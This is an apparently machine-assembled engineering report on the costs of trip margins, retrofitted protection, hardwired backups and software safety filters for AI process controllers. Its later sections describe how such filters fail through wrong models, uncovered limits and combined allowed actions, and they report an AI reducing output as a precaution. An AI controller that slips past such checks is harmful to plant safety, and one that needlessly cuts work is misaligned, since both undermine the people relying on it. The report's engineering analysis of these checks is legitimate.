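Moving from k = 5 to the best value is worth only about $3,000 a year, so k = 5 was nearly right for these figures. Even if a trip cost $10 million instead of $1 million, the best k would rise only to about 5.4, and the wider margin would cost about $0.1 million a year in lost earnings. Engineers who are unsure do better to err on the wide side, because a margin that is half a standard deviation too narrow costs more than four times as much as one that is too wide by the same amount.

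An error in the standard deviation does much more damage. If the AI controller achieves 0.15 bar instead of 0.12 and operators leave the average at 17.4, k falls to 4 and the plant trips 2.9 times a year. If the AI is off and the standard deviation returns to the old controller's 0.20 bar, k falls to 3 and the plant would trip about once every four days.

### Why real plants trip more often than the formula predicts

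The formula describes smooth, steady variation, but most trips in a real plant come from sudden changes, such as a pressure jump when a pump fails or a valve sticks. *Rice Formula for processes with jumps and applications* (2012) extends the formula to such jumps, but engineers still have to supply their frequency and size.

Suppose upsets raise the invented plant's pressure by at least 0.6 bar once every two years, and by at least 0.7 bar once every five. At an average of 17.4 bar, upsets would then cause 0.5 trips a year, 15 times as many as ordinary swings do. Lowering the average to 17.3 bar would give up $0.2 million a year but save $0.3 million a year in trips, so the best margin with upsets included is wider than 4.9 standard deviations.

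A faulty sensor can use up margin without anyone noticing. If the AI's sensor drifts until it reads 0.12 bar too low, the controller holds the true pressure at 17.52 bar while the display still shows 17.40. The switch measures pressure independently, so it starts tripping the plant 2.9 times a year. Operators might well take these for false trips, although the switch is measuring the pressure correctly.

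The AI controller can also encounter conditions it wasn't trained on, such as a new feedstock. Suppose it holds the standard deviation at 0.12 bar for 95% of the year but lets it rise to 0.20 bar in the other 5%. The standard deviation for the whole year is 0.125 bar, only slightly above 0.12. With that figure, the formula predicts 0.09 trips a year, but the plant would actually trip about 4.9 times, almost always during the 5% of the year when the standard deviation is higher. Engineers can catch this only if they calculate the standard deviation separately for different feeds, seasons and operating modes.

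Training may also leave out periods when a relief valve is open. *On Integration of Feedback Control and Safety Systems* (2018) describes a simulated high-pressure separator in which an ordinary controller performed better when engineers changed its tuning according to whether the safety system was active. A learned controller would probably need training with the safety system both active and inactive.

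Rawat and colleagues show that slow, irregular swings can cross a level several times in quick succession, and they warn that the average rate alone can then understate the risk of failure. This matters less for a trip, because the first crossing stops the plant. They also note that crossings become independent when they are very rare, as they would be at k = 5 if the bell curve held.

A short record gives only a rough estimate of a plant's trip rate. If trips occur at random, a plant that has run for five years without one could still have a true rate of 0.6 a year, since about one in 20 plants with that rate would go five years without a trip.

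Plants can avoid some of these trips without moving the average or weakening the protection. At a UK refinery described in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), the safety system could shut down a steam plant before ordinary control had time to recover. Engineers used simulation to work out how much time there was between the trip point and real danger. They then showed that a lower trip point with a time delay would let the controller deal with milder failures while the plant stayed protected. A timer relay can provide such a delay in fixed wiring, but a spring-loaded relief valve opens as soon as the pressure is high enough.

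### When closer running raises the risk

Trips are expensive, but the greater worry is the occasion on which the plant needs a trip and doesn't get one. Engineers estimate how often that happens with a short formula:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The company controls the probability that the device fails on demand by choosing and testing the device. The demand rate depends partly on the plant's operating point. If every crossing of 18.0 bar counts as a demand and the switch fails on 1% of demands, the hazard rate is once in about 3,000 years at k = 5 and once in 34 years at k = 4, with the same switch and tests.

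The second result is too high, because the formula isn't valid when demands are frequent. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), which compares ways of calculating this probability, assumes no more than one demand a year. With 2.9 a year, the first demand after the switch fails reveals the fault, so later ones don't count as separate failures. The corrected result is about once in 74 years.

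Most of these crossings wouldn't be dangerous, because an ordinary swing that passes 18.0 bar almost always turns back well below the vessel's 20.0 bar rating. The demands that matter for safety are upsets large enough to reach the rating if nothing stopped them.

Running closer to the pressure rating also makes dangerous demands on the switch more frequent. At the invented plant's original average of 17.0 bar, an upset has to raise the pressure by 3.0 bar to reach the rating. At 17.4 bar, 2.6 bar is enough. If upsets of at least 3.0 bar occur once in ten years and upsets of at least 2.6 bar once in five, dangerous demands double. The switch then fails to stop the rise, and the relief valve has to act, once in 500 years instead of once in 1,000.

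The AI controller may add demands. If it drove the pressure dangerously high once every two years, a switch that fails on 1% of demands would let one such event through in about 200 years. At the rate HSE assumes for ordinary control, one dangerous failure in about eleven years, the switch would let one through in about 1,100 years. A company with only a few months of experience with its AI controller can't tell which failure rate is closer to the controller's actual rate.

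The 1% may be optimistic. SINTEF warned that manufacturers often quote rates of hidden dangerous failure at least ten times lower than those in general data handbooks. One reason is that manufacturers tend to leave out mistakes in installation and operation. SINTEF's figure for a pressure switch is about 0.018 hidden dangerous failures a year, close to the invented 0.02.

Operators also have less time to act when the plant runs closer to its limit, as in the methanol column that Udugama and colleagues studied. If the number of dangerous upsets at the invented plant doubled, and the shorter warning raised the chance that operators miss one from one in ten to one in five, the switch would face four times as many dangerous demands as before.

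## Pricing protection added to an existing plant

A company can add a protective device to handle more frequent demands on its protection system, or replace a device so that the plant can run closer to its limits. In either retrofit, engineering, installation and lost production can each cost more than the device itself.

### What the company pays for

Fitting a pilot-operated relief valve to the invented plant costs $0.6 million. The breakdown is as invented as the total, but a real estimate needs the same items:

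| Item (all figures invented) | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The valve, its pilot and the sensing tube | $60,000 |
| Engineering and hazard review | Sizing, study of upsets, new settings, drawings and procedures | $180,000 |
| Piping and fitting | New connections, supports, labour and inspection | $300,000 |
| Spares | A second pilot and a stock of seals | $60,000 |
| Total | | $600,000 |

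The engineering costs more than the valve because a new valve affects decisions elsewhere in the plant. Engineers must confirm that it can release gas as fast as the worst upset produces it, and that the outlet pipe can carry the flow. The company also wants to raise the pressure switch from 18.0 to 19.0 bar, so they must check how far the pressure keeps rising after a trip. They then need to update the alarm thresholds and any software bounds on the AI controller. If they leave the bounds unchanged, the AI will keep to the old pressure and the company will gain nothing from the new valve.

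Most of the cost of installing a switch or relay is wiring. Electricians may have to run cable across the site, find space in a full cabinet and prove that the new circuit stops the right equipment.

The plant pays for testing for as long as it keeps the device. At $20,000 a year, testing would take only 1% of the earnings from a valve that brings in $2.0 million a year. The cost matters more for a device that adds safety but no output, especially if technicians can test it only when the plant is stopped.

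### Scheduling the shutdown

Workers can't normally remove a vessel's only relief valve while the vessel is under pressure, so the plant has to stop. Staff may also have to empty and clean the vessel. If a special shutdown costs the invented plant $1 million, the same as a trip, that is almost 17 times the cost of the valve.

The gap can be larger for cheaper devices. *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, which appeared in Power Magazine in 2013, puts the cost of downtime at many large industrial facilities at more than $1 million a day. At $3,000 per protective relay, that is the price of about 330 relays. The article gives no source for the downtime figure and urges utilities to buy relays, but the figure is in line with WIKA's estimate for a hydrocracker.

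During planned maintenance the plant isn't producing anyway, so the retrofit causes no lost production unless it makes the maintenance take longer. The timing changes the payback period considerably:

| All figures invented | Valve earns $2.0 million a year | Another limit caps the gain at $1.0 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Payback if fitted during planned maintenance, for $0.6 million | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |
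| Payback if fitted in a special shutdown, for $1.6 million | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Longest wait for planned maintenance that saves money | 6 months | 12 months |

At the higher rate, waiting six months for planned maintenance gives up $1.0 million in earnings, as much as the special shutdown would cost. The company should therefore wait if the next planned maintenance is two months away, but stop the plant now if it is three years away, because waiting that long would cost $6 million. A special shutdown also adds the risks of another restart, so a company might reasonably wait a little longer than the table suggests.

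Some plants can avoid the choice. If a vessel has two relief valves and a changeover valve that always keeps one of them connected, workers can replace the other while the plant runs.

The lower gain applies if the AI controller is already in use and another limit caps the average pressure at 17.9 bar. If that cap were 17.4 bar, the new valve would earn nothing.

### A hardwired backup for the EPR reactor

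Protection that adds only safety has no payback period of this kind. One example is the backup system for the EPR, a large reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA designed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed the design between 2008 and 2012, before EDF built it at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. ONR (2024) reviewed how its demands had changed the design.

All the control and safety systems in the original British design ran on software. They used two technologies that the same company had first developed. ONR objected that the systems were complex and heavily interconnected, and so alike that one hidden software error might disable both.

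Suppose each of two systems fails on one demand in 1,000 and 5% of the failures have a common cause, as with the invented plant's sensors. Both would fail together on about one demand in 20,000, instead of the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. Adding a separate hardwired backup that fails on one demand in 100 would improve this to one in two million, as long as nothing that disables the software also disables the backup.

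ONR suggested a hardwired backup as one possible solution, and EDF and AREVA adopted it as the Non-Computerised Safety System, which is meant to stop a fault from escalating when the computer-based systems fail. At first the companies committed to the idea without supplying a design, so ONR formally requested one in *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*. By the time of ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the companies had also lowered the reliability they claimed for the software systems and restricted the main protection system to sending data to less important systems. The regulator accepted the result, although the detailed design was still to come.

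ONR says the backup needed substantial design, development, testing and approval, as well as more building space and cooling. It also says the changes it reviewed took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated. It does not give a price for the backup or say whether it delayed the project. NNB GenCo, the EDF company building the plant, later increased the number of protection cabinets from 18 to 36 and added a floor to two buildings. The extra cabinets produce more heat, so the plant also needed more ventilation. Only part of this work was due to the hardwired system. Other causes included new backup ventilation and hotter weather expected at the site.

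The hardwired backup does not account for all of Hinkley Point C's added cost and delay. According to Nuclear Engineering International, EDF now expects the plant to cost £35 billion in 2015 prices and to start in 2030. When the project won approval in 2016, the estimates were £18 billion and 2025. NNB GenCo has said that it made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, using 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR could not identify all the changes, but it estimated that the control and ventilation changes to the safeguard buildings added less than 2% to the concrete in the main civil works. IET's *Hinkley Point C faces further delays as costs continue to mount* reports that EDF attributed the latest delay to slow installation of pipes, cables and other equipment.

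If adding the backup had delayed the whole project by even one month, the delay might well have cost more than the equipment. EDF warned that slipping from 2030 to 2031 would add £1 billion, or about £80 million a month. But ONR says the basic arrangement of the control systems has stayed largely the same since 2012, so the project had years to plan for the backup.

British law lets a company refuse a safety measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ONR notes that the companies never made this argument about the backup, even as the cost became clearer. This is only weak evidence that the backup was good value, since a company that needs a regulator's approval may accept a change rather than dispute it.

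ONR was also reviewing its own decisions in response to public criticism when it called the changes proportionate. A government-commissioned taskforce was more critical of British nuclear regulation as a whole. Building's *Government-commissioned report says risk-averse policies ramping up prices* quotes the taskforce's finding that a fragmented system had led to costly decisions "not proportionate to the actual risk being managed".

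ONR says the backup could pay for itself over the plant's life, because without it the owner would have had to spend much more effort protecting the software from attack, but ONR gives no figures for this either. The saving is plausible for a reactor, where the owner would otherwise have to prove that its software was extremely reliable, but a small chemical plant would probably save much less.

### The relays that few utilities fitted

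In 2007 Idaho National Laboratory badly damaged a diesel generator in a test called Aurora. The test exposed a gap in the protection of generators and large motors on the power grid. Two manufacturers offered relays that detect the dangerous condition and disconnect the equipment.

Power Magazine put the price of the relays at less than a few thousand dollars each. It estimated that a small utility with 20 substations would need 10 to 80 of them, and that a large one with 12,000 substations would need 1,000 to 24,000. At $3,000 each, the small utility would spend $30,000 to $240,000 and the large one $3 million to $72 million.

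Those sums leave out engineering, labour and testing. Power Magazine expected few installation problems, because the relays were the same size as ordinary ones and had similar wiring. But EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) warned that engineers would have to study each power system carefully to find suitable settings for some detection methods. Such a study could easily cost more than a $3,000 relay.

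Few utilities bought relays to protect against the Aurora vulnerability. The US Defense Department, which needs reliable power for its bases, supported a trial at two utilities in 2012 and 2013, according to Control Global's *18 years later* (2025). Control Global's *The Aurora vulnerability is still being shunned by the electric industry* (2019) reported that no other utility had worked with the department on the relays by then. The published accounts of the trial don't include how many relays the utilities fitted or who bought them. Outside the trial, utilities would have had to pay for the relays themselves.

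Joe Weiss, a consultant who supported the trial, wrote most of these accounts and has campaigned for the relays for years. His explanations for the low uptake are still useful, partly because some don't flatter his own side. In *Aurora mitigation status and lack of industry credible response* (2014), he says many utilities thought the test was unrealistic, which he disputes. Many also worried about regulation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, had issued an advisory in 2007 that could bring more substation equipment under its mandatory security rules. A utility that acknowledged the problem might face more audits, which could cost far more than the relays.

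NERC followed this in 2010 with a recommendation to nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners. They had to report their progress every six months but did not have to install anything, which probably mattered a good deal. A congressional report announced by Ed Markey's office (2013), based on responses from more than 100 utilities, found that most complied only with mandatory security standards and had not adopted NERC's voluntary recommendations. The finding covers grid security in general, not just these relays.

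### Why false trips mattered more than the price

Utilities also feared that the relays would disconnect healthy equipment, and a study by the utility Dominion Virginia and the consultancy Quanta predicted such false trips. Weiss calls the study's assumptions "very questionable", but an EPRI report explains why the concern was reasonable. A large, normal change in load can look much like the condition the relay is supposed to detect, so a relay sensitive enough to catch every dangerous case may also trip when nothing is wrong. Quanta also prepared the EPRI report, so it isn't independent support for the Dominion study.

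EPRI rated eight detection methods on cost and on how well they avoid unnecessary trips. It rated five as low-cost, but none of those scored high for avoiding unnecessary trips. The two that did score high had medium and high costs. EPRI also concluded that fitting every generator and motor would not be economically feasible.

The trial produced some evidence against the fear of false trips. One utility supplied several dozen records of disturbances on its grid, and none of them would have tripped the relay. But if there were 36 records, for example, a relay that tripped falsely in about 8% of such disturbances would still have a one-in-20 chance of tripping in none of them. Without the number of relays and the length of the trial, nobody can convert the result into a yearly rate.

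Even a very low rate of false trips would matter. Suppose a small utility installs 80 relays for $240,000, and together they cause one false trip every ten years. That is about 0.001 false trips per relay per year, roughly an eighth of the rate that SINTEF's data imply for a pressure switch. If each trip stops an industrial customer for a day and costs $1 million, false trips cost an average of $100,000 a year, which adds up to more than the price of the relays in less than two and a half years.

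The relays were also separate hardware rather than strictly hardwired protection, because at least one of the two models ran software. According to Control Global, a security company demonstrated at a 2016 conference that it could take control of that model. The case is therefore better evidence of the cost of adding protection than of the benefits of keeping software out of it.

EPRI considered an electromechanical alternative, a lockout relay that keeps a circuit breaker open after a trip until someone resets it. Many substations already have such relays. Using them more widely could mean changing operating procedures and giving up some automatic or remote switching. If a technician has to drive to an unstaffed substation to reset the relay after each trip, the estimate should also include the travel cost.

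### Fitting protection early or late

Lampe (2024), in *On the Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, argues that protection engineers overlook during design is "often costly or even impossible" to add later. Wright and Lampe (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Notes Workbook*, call the earliest phases of design the best time to act. Both documents come from Idaho National Laboratory, which promotes early design changes, and neither passage includes a cost comparison. The claim is still plausible, because engineers can move a pipe or enlarge a room at the design stage by changing a drawing.

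The EPR projects allow a rare comparison because British, Finnish and French regulators all found the same weakness in the design. The Finnish plant, Olkiluoto 3, already had a hardwired backup in its design when ONR was assessing the British version. EDF and AREVA added one to the British version at the design stage. The French plant, Flamanville 3, was further along, so EDF instead duplicated some safety functions between the two existing systems. ONR describes this as a way to achieve a similar outcome, but it doesn't add a layer that software cannot alter. The comparison shows that timing affected the choice of protection, but not how much money an early decision saves, because the costs of the different solutions aren't public.

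Another change at Hinkley Point C, the late replacement of insulation around the main reactor components, created work elsewhere. During its assessment, ONR questioned the original fibrous insulation because loose fibres could clog the cooling system's filters after an accident. NNB GenCo submitted its formal plan to replace the insulation only in 2020. The new metal insulation took up more space, which affected the layout of other equipment. The filters needed a new design, and the pumps needed new tests because the results from Flamanville no longer applied. NNB GenCo called the effort a multi-year recovery project. Adding a protective device late can cause the same kind of redesign and retesting.

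Fitting protection early can cost more than waiting, because the plant may never need it. Suppose a pilot-operated valve would have cost an extra $40,000 when the invented plant was built, compared with $600,000 for the retrofit. Buying it early makes sense if the chance of needing it later is above about 7% ($40,000 divided by $600,000). This ignores interest, which favours waiting, and the earnings lost before a retrofit, which favour buying early. If the company is unsure, it could include a spare connection on the vessel or empty space in a cabinet, so that a later retrofit needs less piping or wiring and perhaps no special shutdown.

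Lampe and Gold say the laboratory's method can also guide retrofits. Wright and Lampe advise engineers to look for both a physical and a digital way to prevent each serious consequence, then compare their costs and benefits. The costs are usually easier to estimate than the benefits.

### Why the benefit is hard to value

A company can measure the extra output from a new relief valve, but its accountants can't record an accident that a relay prevented. Buntz (2018), in *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, interviewed Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, about this problem. Bochman pointed out that a chief financial officer has to judge whether the security chief is asking for the best available measures. Public utility commissions, which oversee utilities' spending and help decide what customers pay for, face much the same question, and neither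 they nor the financial officer is likely to have the engineering knowledge to check the answer.

*Engineering and network security*, a 2026 article by Weiss in Control Global, adds that a company can't assess a risk accurately if it doesn't understand the possible physical consequences. Network specialists may know how someone could reach a controller, and engineers may know what the controller could do to a turbine, but neither group necessarily knows both. A finance officer who hears from only one group gets an incomplete estimate.

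Even with a good estimate of the damage, a utility doesn't know how likely it is. The small utility's 80 relays cost $240,000, or $12,000 a year if they last 20 years. If they would prevent a $100 million loss, they pay for themselves as long as such a loss would otherwise happen more often than about once in 8,300 years. If false trips cost another $100,000 a year, the threshold becomes about once in 900 years. No utility has records long enough to determine whether its losses would be more frequent than either threshold.

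The laboratory's ranking by impact helps a company decide what to protect first without estimating probabilities. But it doesn't give the expected return on a relay, which a finance officer needs to compare the relay with a new pump.

The decision is easier when the protection is cheap, and Bochman told Buntz that some protections cost very little and others nothing. In the laboratory's first pilot, the people who worked closest to the dangerous processes thought of a solution before the laboratory's staff did. Buntz does not report what they chose or what it cost. Bochman's examples of protection include a vibration sensor without software, a backup system, fewer network connections and trusted people in place of some automation.

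A measure that costs nothing to buy can still be expensive to run. Keeping one extra person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. At $100,000 each, they would cost $0.5 million a year, which is almost as much as the hypothetical plant's one-time cost for its new valve.

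## Comparing fixed limits with software substitutes

A company that finds a fixed device too expensive can sometimes replace it with a programmable trip. Relief valves and the mechanical overspeed trips on turbines have established replacements. Software that checks an AI controller's actions before they reach the plant is newer, and researchers have tested it mostly in simulation.

### Closing a valve instead of venting

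A relief valve lets gas out of a vessel, whereas a high-integrity pressure protection system stops more from flowing in. Several sensors measure the pressure. When enough of their readings are too high, a safety controller cuts the power to two shutdown valves in the inlet pipe, and springs push the valves closed. Either valve can stop the flow alone. Engineers could build the controller's logic from relays, which would make the system hardwired, but they usually use software.

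Because the gas stays upstream, the company needs less equipment to dispose of it. In a large plant, many relief valves discharge into shared pipes that lead to a flare, which burns the gas. Engineers size the pipes and the flare for the worst event, often a power failure that makes many vessels vent at once. Suppose ten vessels would each release 50 tonnes an hour, so the flare has to burn 500 tonnes an hour. If four of them get high-integrity systems and engineers assume that one of the four fails, the flare has to burn only 350. When a company wants to add a vessel to an old plant, installing these systems may be much cheaper than building a second flare.

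Process pipes can also cost less. A pipe's wall has to be roughly twice as thick to hold twice the pressure. If the source can reach 200 bar but a reliable system keeps the pipe below 100 bar, the company can buy about half as much steel.

A relief valve opens whatever caused the pressure to rise, and losing that protection is the main drawback of relying on inlet shutdown valves instead. Closing the inlet doesn't help if a fire is heating the vessel or a reaction inside it is producing gas, so the vessel may still need a smaller relief valve for those cases. False trips from two shutdown valves would also cost the invented plant up to $36,000 a year, at the failure rate in SINTEF's later handbook.

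Testing is the larger burden. Suppose three sensors vote two-of-three, either of two valves can stop the flow, and every part has the failure rates from the earlier voting example. The system fails on about 0.15% of demands with annual tests, about 0.06% with tests every six months, and about 0.4% if staff let the interval slip to two years. Of these schedules, only the six-monthly tests would meet a company's promise of 99.9% availability. If each full test meant stopping the plant at a cost of $1 million, the second test each year would cost more than the AI controller earns.

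Moving a valve partway while the plant runs is a cheaper test, but it misses many faults. EPRI's *Turbine Overspeed Trip Modernization* (2006) cites a survey of 552 emergency shutdown valves with 127 critical failures. A partial test can detect a valve that fails to move (46 cases) but not one that leaks when closed (75 cases).

### When the pressure-vessel code allows it

ASME has allowed system design to replace a relief device since 1996, at first as a special case. According to Henry's *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design*, the rule entered the main pressure-vessel code in 2008 as paragraph UG-140 and moved to Part 13 of Section XIII in 2023. Inspectioneering's *ASME Pressure Vessels Without PRDs* (2023) also places most of the requirements in Part 13. Section XIII covers overpressure protection for all kinds of pressurized equipment. It first appeared in 2021, and the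 latest edition is ASME (2025).

A vessel needs no relief device if nothing can raise its pressure above its rating. For example, a pump that can't produce more than 15 bar, even against a closed outlet, can't overpressure a 20 bar vessel. A team that includes operations staff has to confirm that no other credible event could overpressure it.

If the pressure could exceed the rating, the company may rely on instruments, alone or with a smaller relief device, under stricter conditions:

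- Normal operation must stay within the vessel's rating.
- No credible event may take the pressure above 116% of the rating, after a correction for temperature.
- The rise in pressure must be obvious enough for operators or instruments to respond.
- The vessel may not hold only steam, air or hot water, unless that service is critical to preventing a dangerous release or similar harm.
- The company must analyse how reliable the instruments are, and the person in charge of the vessel must sign the study.

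The vessel's owner is responsible for the decision, and local authorities may have to approve it. Companies disagree about what "credible" means. Henry says some ignore any event expected less than once in 10,000 years, however severe. Others might require that a catastrophe be expected no more than once in 100,000 years but accept a small excess of pressure once in 1,000 years. For most high-integrity systems, he says, the hazard analysis calls for at least 99% or 99.9% availability.

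Even when a plant meets these conditions, guidance from the American Petroleum Institute reserves the replacement for cases where a relief device is impractical, such as when the fluid would plug the valve, the hazard is a runaway reaction, or the site would need an unreasonable number of vents. Henry adds that instruments will probably cost more than a relief valve once the company pays for testing, and he expects relief valves to remain the standard choice.

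The invented plant shows why a company might still want to replace its relief valve with a shutdown system. With no relief valve to keep from leaking, it could set the shutdown system to act at the vessel's rating of 20.0 bar. The pressure could then rise another 0.8 bar and still be well below 23.2 bar, which is 116% of the rating. With the AI controller, the average pressure could rise to 19.4 bar, 1 bar above what a pilot-operated valve allows, and the plant would earn another $2.0 million a year. That is the most the relief valve could be costing the plant after an upgrade to the pilot-operated type, assuming no other limit. But the vessel holds an ordinary gas that a valve can vent, so under the institute's guidance the company should keep the valve.

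### Electronic overspeed trips on turbines

Turbines offer the strongest case for replacing a mechanical device with an electronic one. If a large steam turbine suddenly loses its electrical load, the steam that was driving the generator speeds up the rotor. Within seconds the blades can break loose and fly through the casing. EPRI puts the loss at well over $100 million, including lost generation.

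The traditional protection is a spring-loaded weight, or bolt, in the turbine shaft. The faster the shaft spins, the harder the bolt pulls against its spring. At about 110% of normal speed, it moves out far enough to strike a trigger, which drains the oil that holds the steam valves open, so the valves close.

The bolt is inaccurate because friction and changes in the spring alter the turbine speed at which it moves. On a turbine that normally runs at 1,800 revolutions per minute (rpm), EPRI says the trip can occur 50 rpm above or below its setting. A bolt set at 1,980 rpm might therefore act anywhere from 1,930 to 2,030 rpm. If it acts early, it can stop a turbine that the ordinary controller was about to bring back under control. Operators also can't tell that the bolt's setting has drifted until it trips the turbine or fails to.

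Testing the overspeed bolt is a bigger problem, because staff can do it only by running the turbine too fast, usually after disabling the electronic trip that would otherwise act first. If the bolt then sticks, only an operator can stop the turbine. Insurers' data cited by EPRI suggest that about half of recent turbine losses from overspeed happened during these tests.

A test can be more dangerous than the emergencies it prepares for. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bolt fails one time in 100 and the operator standing by misses one failure in ten. Annual tests would then destroy a turbine about once in 1,000 years. If a real emergency occurred once in 20 years, and an independent electronic trip with the same failure rate also protected the turbine, both devices would fail together only once in 200,000 years. The insurers' figure of one half suggests that the real devices were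 much less independent than this, but the comparison explains why so many losses happened during tests.

An electronic trip counts the teeth of a wheel on the shaft as they pass a sensor. Most new systems use three sensors with two-of-three voting. Technicians can feed a false speed signal into one sensor circuit during normal operation while the other two keep protecting the turbine. EPRI cites a standard that calls for the circuit to respond within 1% of the trip speed, or about 20 revolutions in this example.

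Staff still have to test the steam valves. Plant Services' *Power Generation* (2012) quotes advice to test a mechanical trip at least once a year and the electronic circuits every quarter, but notes that the electronic test doesn't move the valve that stops the steam. EPRI calls the valves the least reliable part of the system, so better speed sensing leaves much of the risk unchanged.

The three large turbine makers that EPRI consulted had stopped fitting mechanical trips to new turbines. Two of the largest power-plant insurers also preferred electronic trips, provided they were redundant and checked themselves for faults. The insurers' opinion is better evidence because the turbine makers sell the replacements. Another insurer, AXA XL, recommends at least two independent overspeed devices and accepts either a mechanical or an electronic backup.

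The Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania removed the mechanical trip from one of its turbines in 2014. *Limerick BWR Turbine Control and Protection System Upgrade Success* (Tang, Pietryka and colleagues, 2015) describes how the owner chose what to replace. Old electronics had caused about 60% of the generation lost to failures in its turbine control systems. Trip solenoids, mechanical linkages and overspeed devices had caused another 20–25%, and they were cheap to replace because they were all in one place. The owner and the supplier wrote the paper together. Neither it nor EPRI's report compares trips before and after the upgrade, so the expected drop in false trips is plausible but unmeasured.

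The electronic trip also has new weaknesses. EPRI says a vendor can reduce the chance that one software error disables every channel, but can't eliminate it. If staff can change the trip speed, EPRI considers human error the most likely cause of a catastrophe. A company that wants the benefits without the software could ask for analogue electronics, which compare a voltage with a fixed threshold but usually have fewer self-checks.

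This case gives much weaker support for removing protection to help an AI controller. A generator connected to the grid turns at the speed set by the grid's frequency, so a more accurate overspeed trip doesn't let it produce more power. The operator gains safer tests and probably fewer false trips, but neither benefit depends on AI.

### Filters that override an AI controller

A software safety filter sits between an AI controller and the plant and replaces any action it judges unsafe. Unlike a fixed cap on a setpoint, it can take account of what the plant is doing at that moment. One common method uses a simulation and a simple backup controller. In the invented plant, with the filter's limit set at 17.9 bar, it would work like this:

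1. The AI controller proposes closing an outlet valve slightly for the next ten seconds.
2. The filter simulates that move, followed by the backup controller opening the valve fully.
3. If the simulated pressure stays below 17.9 bar, the filter passes the AI's move to the plant.
4. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's action instead.

Suppose the simulation predicts that the move will raise the pressure by 0.1 bar, and that the pressure will climb another 0.2 bar before the backup stops it. At 17.5 bar, the predicted peak is 17.8 bar, so the filter allows the move. At 17.7 bar, the predicted peak is 18.0 bar, which is the trip point, so the filter blocks it. But if the real pressure climbs another 0.4 bar instead of 0.2, the move that the filter allowed at 17.5 bar will trip the plant.

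Filters can work very well when they have an accurate simulation. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), such a filter prevented every violation in two simulated robot tasks, and the AI performed at least as well as the comparison methods. A filter that estimated safety with a learned approximation reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

The performance loss depends on how strict the filter is. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), unfiltered controllers broke limits in 0.6–7.0% of episodes and filtered ones in none. The strict filter, which also required each plan to improve on the last by a set amount, accepted only 35.7% of the AI's proposals for a vehicle and 4.4% for a robot arm. A more tolerant rule raised both figures above 97%. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating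 Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) reports that a filter reduced performance only minimally, and the filtered controller still cost 64.5% less to run than conventional rules.

A filter protects only the limits that engineers write into it. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that prevented every violation of those limits on six simulated tasks, but the AI still broke limits on speed, angle and rate that the filter didn't cover.

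Errors in the filter's model can be much more damaging. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a simulated vehicle whose filter assumed the wrong tyre grip. The true value was 0.92. Small errors did no harm, but when the assumed value was 0.20 too high or too low, the vehicle left its safe corridor in 40–43% of trials. At an error of 0.30, it did so in about 90%. Assuming too little grip was as dangerous as assuming too much, because the filter's overcautious commands also pushed the vehicle out. An engineer therefore can't make a filter safe simply by choosing pessimistic values. A chemical plant's behaviour also changes as catalysts age and heat exchangers foul.

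A software filter can't prevent every violation, because sometimes no available action is safe. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes a filter that reduced the worst voltage violation on a simulated grid about 5.6-fold but couldn't eliminate it, because the equipment it controlled had too little influence. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), an AI controller kept a simulated grid running for about 50 of 200 steps after a line failed. Adding a filter extended that to 158 steps, but the filter blocked about 24 actions per episode and peak line loading still averaged 14% above the limit. A redesigned controller with the same kind of filter lasted all 200 steps with almost no blocked actions, and most of that improvement came from the better controller rather than a stricter filter.

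### Filters tested on simulated chemical plants

Two 2026 studies are closer to the case of a process plant, though the AI in both was a large language model that handled faults rather than a controller that pushed pressure toward a limit. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a reactor and distillation column with 11 independent safety functions that the AI could not bypass. They ran 20 fault scenarios and compared several ways of checking the AI's actions:

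| How the plant responded to faults | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No AI | 18 |
| Smallest model, actions unchecked | 13 |
| Smallest model, with the same model as judge | 15 |
| Smallest model, with fixed rules | 7 |
| Three other models, with various checks | 5–8 |

Without AI, the faults cost $399,000 at the study's assumed prices. With a check on their actions, the three other models recovered $209,000–265,000 of this. Asking the smallest model to judge its own proposals made the result worse, which is a good reason to use fixed rules or a simulation for the check instead. The best combination still left five stops. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have saved the run.

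*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested an AI on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The AI could change setpoints and switch on prepared control loops, and a filter simulated each proposal six hours ahead. Only three of 156 runs ended in a trip. In those runs, actions that had each passed the filter combined to overfill or drain a vessel many hours later. A relief valve or level switch would not have this weakness, because it responds to the actual pressure or level regardless of what caused it.

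The AI produced 6–12% less than well-tuned conventional control, which had no trips, because the AI reduced production as a precaution. The filter doesn't explain the gap, since it rarely intervened for the main model tested, and turning it off changed none of that model's 39 outcomes. In a small pilot, a stricter gate that handed control to an operator more readily cut the share of time the AI could run the plant alone from 100% to about 41%. For a company that installs AI partly to save operators' time, that could be the filter's largest drawback.

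Both filters also had an advantage that no real plant can offer, because their simulations started from the exact state of the simulated plant and used the same equations. A real filter would rely on sensors, often the same ones the AI uses. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs recent readings, a safe alternative action and a fallback for when its own calculation fails. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), process plants typically need limits that hold at every moment, but most training methods keep them only on average.

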